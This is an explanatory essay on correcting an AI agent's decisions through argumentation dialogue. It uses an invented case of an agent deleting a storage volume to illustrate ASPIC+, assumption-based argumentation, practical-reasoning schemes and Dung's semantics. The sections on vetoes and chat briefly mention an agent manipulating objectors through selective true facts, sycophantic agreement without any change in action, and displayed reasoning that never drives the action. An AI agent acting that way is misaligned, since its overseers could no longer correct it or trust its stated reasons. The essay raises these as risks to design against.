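# Correcting an AI agent's decision through argumentation dialogue

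## What it means to correct a decision by argument

An AI agent chooses actions and carries them out, such as booking a flight, merging a change into a company's software or deleting a file. Someone who thinks one of its choices is wrong (the objector) can try to correct it through an argumentation dialogue. The objector gives a reason against the choice, and the agent may answer. Rules fixed in advance determine whose reasons are accepted and therefore what the agent does.

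The idea comes from computational argumentation, a branch of AI research that represents reasons and objections in a form a computer can evaluate. The field is more than thirty years old, but for most of that time it depended on knowledge bases and rules that experts wrote by hand, which kept it out of most practical settings (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026, *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*). Large language models have reduced this dependence because they can turn ordinary text into arguments. They also drive many of today's agents, and so have increased the number of decisions people might want to dispute.

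All of this assumes that somebody can set out the agent's decision as premises and inferences, and that changing them would change what the agent does. That assumption is nearly trivial for a hand-written rule system, but not for a language model agent.

### An agent that deletes a volume

The following case is invented, as an illustration. A company runs an agent that keeps its storage costs down. The agent decides to delete a volume, which is a block of disk space that servers use like a separate drive. Its reasoning goes like this:

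1. The access log shows no reads of this volume in the last 90 days.
2. A volume that nobody has read for 90 days is normally unused.
3. The agent should delete unused volumes.
4. So the agent should delete this volume.

This is an argument, which consists of premises joined to a conclusion by one or more inference steps. The two steps here go from "unread" to "unused" and from "unused" to "delete". Line 2 is a defeasible rule, an inference rule that normally holds but allows exceptions. Most everyday reasoning uses such rules. The word "normally" makes line 2 believable, but it also means that the rule will sometimes give the wrong answer.

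An engineer might object that the log omits one service. If that is true, line 1 is worthless as evidence, since the missing service could be reading the volume every hour. Someone in finance might object that auditors read the volume once a year. In that case the log is accurate but the volume is still in use, and 90 days without a read is normal. A company lawyer might object that the volume is under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve records because of a lawsuit or an investigation. The agent then shouldn't delete the volume, even if the lawyer agrees that it is unused.

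Each objection is itself an argument that attacks the agent's argument, meaning that it counts against a premise, an inference or the conclusion. The agent may attack an objection in turn, for example by replying that the hold has expired. If nobody can answer that reply, the lawyer's objection fails, but the finance department's objection is still unanswered, so the agent still should not delete the volume.

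A dialogue protocol sets which moves are legal at each point of a dialogue, what those moves commit a speaker to, and when the dialogue ends. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that these rules should vary with the purpose of the exchange, because a dispute about a fact calls for inquiry, while competing plans call for deliberation. A protocol for the storage agent might require it to show a record that the hold expired or withdraw the reply. It should also stop the agent from deleting anything while an objection is open, because a deleted volume cannot be recovered.

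### Contestability

A decision is contestable when a person can challenge it on stated grounds and the decision changes if the challenge succeeds. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) break this property into four parts in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*. The system must explain its decisions, the challenger must give grounds, the two must be able to interact in natural or formal language, and the system must be able to correct any problem a successful challenge reveals. Without this last part, which they call redress, even a successful challenge would leave the decision unchanged.

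They represent the decision-making part of the system as a model *M* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *M*(*x*). A challenge can target the output *y*, how *M* got from *x* to *y*, or *M* as a whole. In their example, a bank has three rules: an applicant who has a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, continuously employed applicants get a loan, and all other applicants do not.

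Suppose the bank turns down an applicant who took parental leave. The applicant can object to the refusal without needing an explanation. An applicant who can see the rules can also object to the step that treated parental leave as a gap in employment. Leofante and colleagues consider this a more powerful challenge than one based on knowing only that career breaks counted against the application. A regulator who reads the same rules could object to the definition of continuous employment for all applicants, and the remedy might then be an exception for parental leave or training. In the storage case, "keep this volume", "unread doesn't mean unused here", and "90 days is too short a test for any volume" are likewise three different complaints that call for different repairs.

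*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that a clear explanation can still describe an unacceptable decision. A bank that refuses a loan might truthfully say that it took the applicant's age into account. That explains the refusal but does not justify it under anti-discrimination law. To justify it, the bank would have to show how the decision follows from a policy it is entitled to have, for instance that the applicant must be of legal age and that the loan must end before retirement. On this view, contesting a decision means testing it and the reasons for it against norms that come from outside the machine.

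Dignum and colleagues also sketch a procedure in which the person affected by the decision and a representative of the system take turns arguing. The representative may open with a bare assertion ("your loan should be rejected"), which the other side can dispute simply by asserting the opposite. This has the same effect as asking "why?" and forces the representative to give a reason. Bare assertions are the weakest arguments in the scheme, and those that rest on the system's input data, such as the age on an identity card, are the strongest. The ranking of arguments in between depends on the context. The appeal succeeds if the representative runs out of strong enough replies and fails if the challenger does.

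They also list kinds of objection, and the storage objections fit the list fairly well. The gap in the log is a factual error. The legal hold is an appeal to a norm. The yearly audit is an example of what they call a misplaced "counts-as", because the agent counted an unread volume as an unused one. If a computer is to arbitrate, the institution has to decide in advance which kinds of argument and evidence to admit, and Dignum and colleagues add that people should be able to contest this list too.

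Dignum and colleagues treat the system as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs, so that their scheme will fit any algorithm. Leofante and colleagues want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they reflect the reasoning that produced the output. When the system is treated as a black box, the representative can lose the argument and the bank can reverse its refusal, which may be all the applicant wants. But the reversal alone doesn't change whatever produced the refusal, so the next applicant with the same history may well get the same answer. Reversing a single decision is a local correction, while a global correction also changes later decisions of the same kind. Dignum and colleagues assign local corrections to appeals and global ones to audits, so a single objector would not normally obtain both.

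Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) guarantees people "at least the right [...] to contest the decision" when an organisation relies on a contract or their consent to make a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes a European Commission proposal to make such automated decisions easier, but Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported in late October that none of the reform package was law yet. Dignum and colleagues point out that the regulation does not set out a procedure for contesting a decision, and a dialogue protocol is one possible procedure. The article would usually not cover an agent's decision to delete a storage volume, but there is a practical case for making such decisions contestable,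 because the people around the agent have information that it lacks.

### Explanations, vetoes, chats and debates

Several familiar arrangements look similar to correction by argument and do a different job.

An explanation runs in one direction. Leofante and colleagues complain that the usual methods are one-shot, with no room for a follow-up question, and shallow, with nothing about the steps that led to the output. Some methods tell a rejected applicant what to change to get accepted, which assumes that the decision was right. The storage agent could accurately say that it would have kept the volume if anyone had read it in the last 90 days, but the lawyer can do nothing with that explanation. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation without identifying what it was based on.

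A person can veto the deletion of the volume by clicking "no", without giving a reason. Vetoes are very valuable when an action can't be undone, and nothing in the theory of argument can replace them. But the agent learns nothing from the click about audits or legal holds, so it may propose the same deletion next week. Vetoes also require a person who is in a position to use them. Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that passing a decision up to a human achieves little if the human lacks the context, time or expertise to judge it.

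Argument has the opposite weakness, because an objector can be right and still lose for lack of evidence or the right words. An agent that argues well might even talk people out of sound objections without lying, by choosing which true facts to mention. Research on corrigibility addresses a similar problem, which is how to build AI systems that accept correction even when they have an incentive to ignore or manipulate their overseers. Leofante and colleagues regard corrigibility as a related but narrower problem. The storage agent should probably have both a stop button that needs no argument and an argument channel that changes what the agent proposes afterwards.

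In free-form chat, a user might type "don't delete that, the auditors need it". The model may agree and drop the plan, agree but carry on, or reject the objection, and no rule determines which response the objection warrants. Agreement is also weak evidence that the argument corrected the decision, because language models can be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear.

Vasileiou and colleagues insist that their design is more than chatting, because the language model only suggests arguments and a separate program, the solver, computes which of them stand. In their example, a system recommends a drug because the symptoms match a certain condition and the drug treats that condition effectively. A physician attacks the second reason by adding that this patient has a contraindication. The solver recomputes the status of every argument, and the recommendation may change to avoiding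 the drug. Anyone can work out the effect of the physician's objection from the rules. According to Mirsky and colleagues, the formal guarantees of such designs hold only if the arguments that the language model extracted are accurate and complete.

AI safety via debate is probably the easiest of these to confuse with correction by argument. In that proposal, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, typically a human, picks the winner. The hope is that this would let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Experiments on debate mostly test whether the judge reaches the right answer. In correction by argument, the person is one of the parties arguing, and often the one who has the decisive fact. Two debating AIs would not bring up the legal hold if the only record of it was in the lawyer's inbox.

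### Five conditions for a correction channel

For a sound objection to change what an agent does, five conditions must all hold. The parts that Leofante and colleagues list cover much of this, but "redress" combines three things that can fail separately: whether the objection succeeded, whether the agent then acted differently, and for how long. Even if each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, a sound objection would change what the agent does only about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power).

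1. The decision's grounds are exposed. The objector sees the premises and inferences on which the deletion really depends. A plausible story that the agent composed afterwards will not do, because an objector can demolish the story and leave the decision where it was.

2. The objector can find the faulty step. Exposed grounds are no help to someone who can't read them, or who faces four hundred of them. The three objections to the deletion came from three people, and the engineer who knew about the gap in the log may never have heard of the audit. Vasileiou and colleagues count it among the open questions how easily people can locate and correct mistakes in such systems, and whether doing so takes longer than working without the system.

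3. A rule settles whether the objection succeeds. The agent says that the hold has expired and the lawyer says that it has not. Something other than persistence or rank has to determine which argument stands, and both sides should be able to check the result.

4. The agent's action follows the result. A solver may mark "delete this volume" as defeated while the process that deletes volumes carries on, either because nobody connected the two or because the deletion had already begun. With a language model agent there is a further possibility, that the arguments on display never controlled the action at all.

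5. The correction lasts as long as it should. The right length differs from one objection to the next. A legal hold should protect the volume until the hold ends and no longer. The audit exception should last for years, and it probably ought to cover other archives that people open once a year. The gap in the log should block every deletion that relies on that log, for any volume the missing service might use, until somebody repairs it. If the agent forgets too soon, the same people have to win the same argument every quarter. If it never forgets, the company ends up paying to store volumes that nobody needs, on the strength of objections that stopped being true long ago.

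## Breaking a decision into premises and inferences

The engineer, the finance department and the lawyer can object to different parts of the storage agent's decision only if the decision is divided into parts. Structured argumentation does this by building each argument out of small steps that people can dispute one at a time. One well-developed approach is ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project called ASPIC. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, stresses that ASPIC+ is a framework and not a finished system. The designer supplies the content, and the framework determines how that content combines into arguments and how the arguments can conflict.

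The designer has to choose:

- a logical language, in which every sentence has a negation (written ¬);
- strict rules (→), whose conclusion must be true if their premises are, and defeasible rules (⇒), whose premises only support the conclusion;
- names for the defeasible rules, so that people can state that a particular rule does not apply;
- a knowledge base, made up of axioms, which nobody may attack, and ordinary premises, which anybody may.

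An argument is either a single item from the knowledge base or a rule applied to the conclusions of smaller arguments. It is usually drawn as a tree, with the premises at the leaves and the final conclusion at the root. The smaller arguments inside it are its subarguments.

Writing the storage decision this way exposes a gap. The agent's first line was that the access log shows no reads, while its second line was about volumes that nobody has read. Getting from one to the other takes a premise that the agent never stated, which is that the log records reads by every service. With that premise added, the argument about a volume *v* looks like this:

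- A1: The log shows no reads of *v* in 90 days. (An axiom, since anyone can open the log.)
- A2: The log is complete. (An ordinary premise.)
- A3: A1, A2 → nobody has read *v* in 90 days.
- A4: A3 ⇒ *v* is unused. (Rule d1.)
- A5: A4 ⇒ the agent should delete *v*. (Rule d2.)

The step to A3 is strict because if the log is complete and contains no reads, no read occurred. The other two steps allow exceptions.

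### Where the three objections land

ASPIC+ defines three kinds of attack. An objector undermines an argument by concluding the opposite of one of its ordinary premises, undercuts it by concluding that one of its defeasible rules does not apply here, and rebuts it by concluding the opposite of a conclusion drawn with one of those rules.

The engineer undermines A2. If the log omits a service, it isn't complete, and A3, A4 and A5 all depend on the log being complete. A1 is still true, because the log does show no reads.

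The finance department undercuts the step from A3 to A4. Its argument is "auditors read *v* once a year ⇒ ¬d1(*v*)", where ¬d1(*v*) means that rule d1 does not apply to volume *v*.

The lawyer rebuts A5 with "*v* is under a legal hold ⇒ the agent should not delete *v*". This does not attack anything up to A4. A5 also rebuts the lawyer's argument, because their conclusions are opposite.

Undercutting is the least familiar of the three. It comes from the philosopher John Pollock, whose standard example is an object that looks red under a red light. Under that light, looking red is no longer a reason to think the object is red, but the light isn't evidence that the object is some other colour. According to Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, Pollock worked out his theory in 1979 but held it back at first because he didn't think anyone would be interested. He published it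 in 1987.

Nobody can attack A3 directly, because it follows strictly from A1 and A2. Suppose a technician saw a server read *v* last Tuesday. Then A1 or A2 must be false, and since A1 is an axiom, the technician's evidence counts against A2. To allow this attack on A2, the designer has to include the reversed form of the strict rule ("the log shows no reads, but somebody did read *v* → the log is not complete"). Prakken shows that a system without such reversed rules can accept both that a man is a bachelor and that he isn't.

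The rule's name, d1(*v*), includes the volume *v*, so ¬d1(*v*) blocks the rule for that volume only. In Prakken's example, if "birds fly" has one name for all birds, then blocking the rule for Tweety the penguin also blocks it for Polly, who can fly. Giving the rule a separate name for each bird limits the exception to Tweety. In the storage case, the finance department could ask for a more general correction by proposing the rule "auditors read *x* once a year ⇒ ¬d1(*x*)", which exempts every volume that auditors read once a year and leaves the 90-day test in place for the rest.

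### When an attack succeeds

An attack that succeeds is called a defeat, and its success can depend on how the arguments are ranked. Undermining succeeds unless the attacking argument ranks strictly below the premise it attacks, and rebutting succeeds unless it ranks strictly below the subargument whose conclusion it contradicts. If the company ranks "keep whatever is under a legal hold" above "delete unused volumes", the lawyer's argument defeats A5, but A5 does not defeat the lawyer's argument. If neither ranks higher, they defeat each other, and the outcome depends on the rule for deciding which arguments survive.

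An undercutting attack succeeds however the arguments are ranked. Modgil and Prakken (2018) reason in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* that undercutting an inference already expresses a preference for not drawing it, so a ranking that overrode the undercutter would contradict that preference. This gives the finance department a strong position, but the agent can still attack the undercutter, for instance by showing that the auditors moved to another archive last year.

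It also means wording matters more than it should. "Auditors read it every year, so 90 days of silence tells you nothing" is an undercutter, while "Auditors read it every year, so it's in use" is a rebuttal of A4, which can lose if the ranking favours the agent's rule. The people in finance probably mean both, and the person or language model that translates their sentence into the formal language has to notice that.

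ASPIC+ lets the designer rank arguments in any way. Two common methods start from a ranking of the individual rules and premises. The last-link method compares only the last defeasible rules in each argument, while the weakest-link method compares all the uncertain elements. Prakken illustrates the difference with a professor who snores in a library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and misbehaviour is a ground for denying access, but professors normally get access. The rule that snoring is misbehaviour is the weakest of the three, and the rule about denying access is the strongest. The library may therefore turn the professor away under last-link but not under weakest-link.

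Many people think last-link gives the better answer there, because the real conflict is between two rules about access. But Prakken then gives an example with the same form. Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and Scots tend to like whisky, but this person is a fitness lover, and fitness lovers tend not to like it. Here weakest-link seems right, since doubt about an early step should carry through to the conclusion. So there is a case for using last-link to reason about norms and weakest-link to reason about facts.

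The storage agent does both. Rule d1 is a generalisation about how people use disks, and d2 is company policy. Under last-link, only d2 would count in a conflict with another policy, however weak the evidence that the volume is unused. That seems bad for an agent whose actions nobody can undo.

Last-link also ranks a bare premise above any argument that uses even one defeasible rule. Suppose the engineer argues that the log probably omits the billing service, and the only evidence is that the log has no entries from it. That argument would lose to the agent's unsupported premise that the log is complete. The designer can avoid this by writing disputable facts as defeasible rules with nothing before the arrow, an option Prakken describes. A company may also not have decided how to rank its engineers' reports against its logs. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured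 Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) studies the case in which the ranking is only partly known.

### What a single claim would lose

If the agent had said only "this volume should go", the only possible objection would be "no, it shouldn't". That is a rebuttal, so the ranking would decide every dispute. The outcome would depend on the engineer's standing relative to the agent's, and the engineer's knowledge of the log would make no difference.

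Without separate premises and inferences, nobody could tell which parts of the reasoning survive an objection, either. After the lawyer's objection, the company still has good reason to think the volume is unused, so it could move the data to cheaper storage without breaching the hold. After the engineer's objection, it no longer has reason to think even that nobody reads the volume. The engineer's objection also counts against every other deletion that relies on A2. If the agent made only bare claims, somebody would have to object to each one separately.

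Modgil and Prakken add that applying preferences between arguments also requires knowing their structure. A system that compares only whole arguments might rank the engineer's objection above the premise "the log is complete" but below the full argument for deletion. It would then reject the premise but accept the deletion that depends on it. ASPIC+ avoids this by comparing an objection with the specific part of the argument it attacks.

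### Assumption-based argumentation

*A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) defines an assumption-based argumentation (ABA) framework as a language, a set of rules, a set of assumptions, and one or more contraries for each assumption, which are sentences that count against it. An argument uses the rules to deduce a conclusion from assumptions. One argument can attack another only by concluding a contrary of an assumption the other uses.

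In ABA, the case for deletion would rest on three assumptions: the log is complete, people use this volume in the normal way, and nothing forbids deleting it. The contraries would be "the log omits a service", "people read this volume only rarely" and "there is a legal hold". All three objections would have the same form, and an objector would only need to read the list of assumptions, but somebody has to put each assumption on that list. Basic ABA also has no ranking, although *ABA+* (2016) adds one.

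Prakken discusses a difficulty with using classical logic to treat all attacks as attacks on premises. ABA might suggest this approach, because it is a special case of ASPIC+ with no defeasible rules and no axioms. The difficulty is that in classical logic, every "if P then Q" also gives "if not Q then not P". For example, "men usually have no beard" would give "people with beards are usually not men". Adding the condition "if everything is normal" does not help, because the reversed rule then has the same condition and is just as absurd.

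### A scheme for arguments about action

ASPIC+ says nothing about which rules make sensible arguments. Argument schemes fill some of that gap. A scheme is a common pattern of reasoning that gives its conclusion provisional support, and it comes with critical questions that test whether the support holds. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued many of them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, use an extended version of his scheme for practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. It has five slots, filled in here for the storage agent:

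- Circumstances: nobody uses the volume, and the company pays for it every month.
- Action: delete the volume.
- Result: the volume no longer exists.
- Goal: the storage bill is lower.
- Value: thrift.

Walton's scheme had a single element, the goal, where this one has three. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, explain the change with the example of a man in Liverpool who plans to catch the 1.30 train to London. His alternatives depend on what he wants from the trip. If he wants to be in London by 4.30, he could drive instead. If he wants to see a friend who is about to leave for Australia, he could say goodbye at Heathrow. If friendship is what matters to him, a phone call and an apology might do.

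The scheme has sixteen critical questions, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a seventeenth for actions whose effect depends on somebody else. Each question marks a place to object:

| Critical question | A possible objection to the deletion |
|---|---|
| 1. Are the circumstances as described? | The log omits a service. |
| 2. Will the action have the stated result? | A backup job will recreate the volume overnight. |
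| 3. Will the result include the goal? | The company has prepaid for the space, so the bill won't fall. |
| 4. Does the goal promote the value? | A client refunds the storage bill, so a lower one saves nothing. |
| 5. Is there another way to get the same result? | The volume's owner could delete it after checking it. |
| 6. Is there another way to reach the goal? | Archive storage costs much less. |
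| 7. Is there another way to promote the value? | The company could cancel software licences that nobody uses. |
| 8. Does a side effect harm the same value? | Rebuilding the data for the auditors would cost more than storing it. |
| 9. Does a side effect harm another value? | Deletion would breach a legal hold. |
| 10. Does the action promote another value? | Deletion would also protect customers' privacy. |
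| 11. Does the action rule out another worthwhile action? | Engineers could no longer use the volume to test a recovery tool. |
| 12–15. Are the circumstances, action, result and goal possible? | The agent has no permission to delete volumes. |
| 16. Is the value a legitimate one? | Thrift shouldn't count where medical records are concerned. |
| 17. Will others do their part? | The backup team may not keep the copy that the plan assumes. |

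Question 10 challenges the agent's justification without opposing the deletion. The engineer's and the finance department's objections both fall under question 1, because the scheme has a single element for the circumstances. Only the ASPIC+ argument distinguishes an inaccurate log from a faulty inference about disuse, but it contains nothing that would lead anyone to ask about archive storage.

Prakken treats a scheme as a defeasible rule and its critical questions as pointers to counterarguments, so someone still has to build the counterargument. In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*, McBurney and Parsons are stricter and hold that nobody should accept the conclusion until every question has a satisfactory answer. Their rule would work much better for an engineer who suspects that the log is incomplete but can't prove it.

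The original scheme also covers only an action's immediate consequences. Deleting the volume saves money this month, but the auditors may not miss it until next spring. *Taking the Long View*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, extends the scheme to such longer-term consequences.

### Hard cases

The premise that the log is complete stayed hidden until somebody wrote the argument out in full. Most objectors will face arguments that nobody has written out this way. Undercutting helps because the finance department can attack the step from "unread" to "unused" even though the agent never listed "people use this volume normally" as a premise. Prakken points out that everyday rules seldom come with a complete list of exceptions. Critical questions also help. McBurney and Parsons use the questions from Walton's scheme for expert opinion, which cover the expert's field, trustworthiness and evidence,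 among other things, and add one about self-interest. They apply the scheme to an epidemiologist whose advice rests on a computer model, and then to the model itself. An objector who applied it to the access log would soon ask whether the log could have recorded every read.

Whoever writes the argument down decides which objections are possible, and neither remedy works if they have ruled out attacks on the faulty step. If the agent's argument had used a strict rule to infer "nobody has read *v*" from "the log shows no reads", the engineer would have had nothing to attack. Making A2 an axiom would have had the same effect. ASPIC+ also lets designers leave a defeasible rule unnamed, so that nobody can undercut it.

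It is harder to object when the agent has overlooked an option, because everything in the agent's argument may be true. For example, the volume is unused and deleting it would cut the bill, but moving it to an archive would have been better. Questions 5, 6, 7 and 11 cover such cases. In ASPIC+, the objector would build a new argument for archiving the volume and add that the agent can't both archive and delete it, which makes the new argument a rebuttal.

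But the formal version of question 6 covers only alternative actions that are already in the model. If the model has no "archive" action, nobody can propose archiving as an alternative way to reach the goal. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a fixed stock of plans can consider only the options it has been given, which makes the designer responsible for them. They answer that arguments about action give only provisional support, so people can always reopen the discussion. Fan and Toni offer a more concrete remedy, in which the participants build the framework during the dialogue by contributing rules, assumptions and contraries. An objector could then add the archive as an option, though the agent would still need the means to use it.

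The approach works worst when an error is spread over many weak reasons. For example, an agent might rely on forty small signs that a volume is unused, such as its old name, its lack of a label, and the fact that its owner has left the company. Each sign is real, but the agent gives all of them slightly too much weight, so no single step is wrong enough to attack.

A designer could write each of the forty signs as a separate argument. An objector who defeated one would then face thirty-nine more, and the usual rankings compare arguments one at a time, so they can't represent the forty as weak individually but strong together. The designer could instead write a single rule with forty premises. Prakken allows for this, since a defeasible rule that uses more information can be stronger than one that uses less. But then an objector who refutes one trivial sign defeats the whole argument, even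 if the other thirty-nine would have been enough. To prevent that, the designer would need another rule for every sufficient combination of signs, out of about 1.1 trillion possible combinations.

One reply is that reasons shouldn't add up at all. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) uses ASPIC+ to model the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an action is permissible if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The framework compares one person's reason with another's, so the number of reasons on each side makes no difference. This is a respectable view of moral claims but a poor one of evidence, because forty independent signs that a volume is unused are stronger evidence than one. Frameworks that give arguments numerical strengths handle this better, though an objector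 may then have to dispute the numbers.

People can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about the deletion, because finance cares about thrift and a research team cares about keeping old data. Atkinson and colleagues accept that rational people can disagree in this way because they rank values differently. They propose settling the facts first, and one of their examples suggests why. An agent called Kay proposes giving a heart patient no treatment, which would save money, assuming that the patient's blood platelets are not very sticky. Jay knows that they are, and proposes aspirin for safety. Kay knows that the patient has had gastritis, and objects that aspirin could cause dangerous acidity if no drug is available to protect the stomach. A third agent, El, knows that one is available. The agents don't differ in how they score cost and safety, so the apparent conflict between these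 values came from facts that each agent was missing.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues make a similar separation. They recommend entering the facts as axioms, so that people can dispute only the moral questions. Each person has a threshold for each value, and a consequence of the action counts as a reason for that person only if it promotes or violates the value strongly enough. The research team could then object to losing the data even if nobody in finance saw any harm in it. But the engineer would have to dispute the log before it was entered, because nobody can attack an axiom.

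People can also argue about how to rank values. In one of Prakken's examples, two people disagree about whether newspapers may report on a politician's health. One appeals to privacy. The other replies that the politician is a cabinet minister whose illness might affect her work, so the public has an interest in knowing. The first person accepts this but answers that the illness is unlikely to affect her work, and that privacy takes priority when the likelihood is small. Similarly, the research team could argue that preserving the data should take priority over thrift when the saving is a few dollars a month and the data is irreplaceable.

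If finance still isn't persuaded, Atkinson and colleagues suggest negotiating or appealing to someone with authority over the choice, much as government advisers establish the facts and ministers decide between the options. They accept that some disputes about values will end in disagreement.

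## Deciding which arguments survive

An objection may defeat the agent's argument, a reply may defeat the objection, and a further objection may defeat the reply. A correction procedure therefore needs a rule for determining which arguments survive when all of them are considered together. Most of the field uses rules from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's 1995 paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. The paper starts from the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" and works out what having the last word means when many arguments attack one another.

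His argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* lists which argument attacks which. It can be drawn as a graph with an arrow for each attack. The content of the arguments no longer matters, only the arrows. When ASPIC+ supplies the arguments, only successful attacks become arrows, so the graph already reflects any ranking.

The storage dispute needs four arguments to begin with:

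- Delete: the agent's full argument for deleting the volume.
- Hold: the lawyer's argument that the agent should not delete a volume under a legal hold.
- Expired: the agent's reply that the hold has expired.
- Audit: the finance department's argument that the 90-day rule does not apply to this volume.

Suppose the company ranks legal holds above saving money. Then Hold attacks Delete, but Delete does not attack Hold. Expired attacks Hold, and Audit attacks Delete.

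### Sets of arguments that defend themselves

Whether an argument survives depends on which others survive with it, so Dung's definitions apply to sets of arguments. A set *S* defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, *S* contains something that attacks the attacker. The other definitions build on this:

- *S* is conflict-free if no argument in *S* attacks an argument in *S*.
- *S* is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
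- *S* is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

For example, {Hold, Audit} is conflict-free but not admissible, because nothing in it attacks Expired. An admissible set can be defended against every attack, though it may leave out many arguments. The empty set is always admissible, since it has no members to defend. Dung showed that every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. Every stable extension is also preferred, but some frameworks have no stable extension.

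### Computing the grounded extension

Dung's characteristic function *F* takes a set of arguments and returns everything that the set defends:

*F*(*S*) = {*A* in *AR* : *S* defends *A*}

The grounded extension is the smallest set for which *F*(*S*) = *S*. If the framework is finite, applying *F* repeatedly, starting from the empty set (∅), produces this extension once the result stops changing. The first round collects the arguments that have no attackers, and each later round adds whatever the arguments collected so far defend.

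Before the finance department speaks up, the framework contains only Delete, Hold and Expired:

- *F*(∅) = {Expired}
- *F*({Expired}) = {Expired, Delete}
- *F*({Expired, Delete}) = {Expired, Delete}

Nothing attacks Expired, which removes the only attacker of Delete, so the agent may go ahead. After the audit objection, the result is different:

- *F*(∅) = {Expired, Audit}
- *F*({Expired, Audit}) = {Expired, Audit}

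An unanswered argument now attacks Delete, so the volume stays, even though the lawyer's objection still fails. The agent's subargument that nobody has read the volume in 90 days is still accepted, but its subargument that the volume is unused no longer is.

If the agent then shows that the auditors moved to another archive last year, this new argument attacks Audit, and Delete returns to the grounded extension in the second round. Reinstatement is the recovery of an argument when another argument defeats its attacker.

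None of these graphs contains a cycle. Dung proved that a framework without an infinite chain of attacks has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. A finite set of arguments can have such a chain only if its attacks form a cycle, because the chain must repeat arguments. For a finite set, the choice between these definitions therefore matters only if there is a cycle.

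### Ties between agent and objector

In a tie, two arguments attack each other, which is the shortest circle they can form. Suppose the company has never ranked legal holds against saving money, so Delete and Hold attack each other, and nobody has raised any other argument. Both have an attacker, so *F*(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty.

Delete and Hold attack each other, and neither has any other attacker, so {Delete} and {Hold} are both admissible. They can't be combined, so each is a preferred extension, and each is also stable. Both are complete extensions, as is the empty set. Choosing the smallest complete extension prevents an argument from being accepted merely because it defends itself.

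An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every extension of the chosen kind, and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. Under preferred semantics, Delete and Hold are both credulously but not sceptically accepted. Grounded semantics has only one extension, so the two standards accept the same arguments.

Prakken divides the arguments outside the grounded extension into two groups. An argument is overruled if a member of the grounded extension attacks it, and otherwise it is defensible. A defensible argument can still keep another argument from being accepted. Suppose the company does rank legal holds first, but the evidence that this hold has expired is exactly as good as the evidence that it hasn't. Hold and Expired then attack each other, Hold attacks Delete, and the grounded extension is empty again. An objection that has not itself been accepted therefore stops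 the agent from deleting the volume. Prakken mentions the name "zombie arguments" for objections like this, which are neither accepted nor overruled.

### Which standard should an irreversible act meet?

Prakken thinks the choice between sceptical and credulous reasoning depends on the application. A judge deciding whether a suspect is guilty should be sceptical. A software agent with two conflicting goals may reason credulously to achieve at least one of them.

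When the storage agent is about to delete something, its position is more like the judge's than the lawyer's. Under the credulous standard it could delete the volume in a tie, because {Delete} is a coherent position, whereas the lawyer would only have produced an equally good argument. Wrongly keeping the volume means the company pays for another month of storage and can delete it later, but wrongly deleting it loses the data for good. The agent should therefore delete only if Delete is in the grounded extension.

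A credulous standard would probably be good enough for moving the volume to cheaper storage, which the company can reverse. Sometimes waiting is the irreversible choice, for instance if a full disk will crash a hospital's booking system at midnight. An empty grounded extension contains no argument for keeping the volume either, so the company has to decide separately what the agent does when neither side wins.

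The drawback of the cautious standard is that an objector can block almost anything. A tie is enough to stop the deletion, and an undercutting attack succeeds however the company ranks the arguments. An employee could answer every proposal with "another team might be relying on this". If the system admits that as an attack and the agent can't refute it, the volume stays. If that one objection kept 500 volumes at $40 a month each, it would cost the company $240,000 a year.

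The company could rank bare assertions at the bottom, as Dignum and colleagues do, and require evidence for every undercutter. That would stop the employee, but also the engineer who has good reason to suspect the log and can't yet prove it. A better compromise might be to let an unsupported objection suspend the deletion for two weeks, and to drop the objection if no evidence appears by then. Dung's theory has no deadlines, so the deadline would have to be part of the dialogue protocol.

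An intermediate standard accepts only the arguments that belong to every preferred extension. It gives a different answer from grounded semantics when two replies contradict each other but both defeat the same objection. Suppose a court register shows that the hold ended in March, while the legal department's database shows that nobody ever issued one. Each record attacks the other, and both attack Hold. The grounded extension is empty, but there are two preferred extensions, one for each record, and Delete is in both.

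The lawyer loses either way, but that may not be enough reason for the agent to go ahead. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, questions a closely related inference, in which every extension supports the same conclusion but by different arguments. In his main example, Bob must decide quickly about an investment, and both his rich parents are dying. His sister reports that their mother will leave him enough money and their father nothing. His brother reports the reverse. Bob inherits enough on either account, but Horty thinks he may reasonably doubt both, because each report undermines the credibility of the other.

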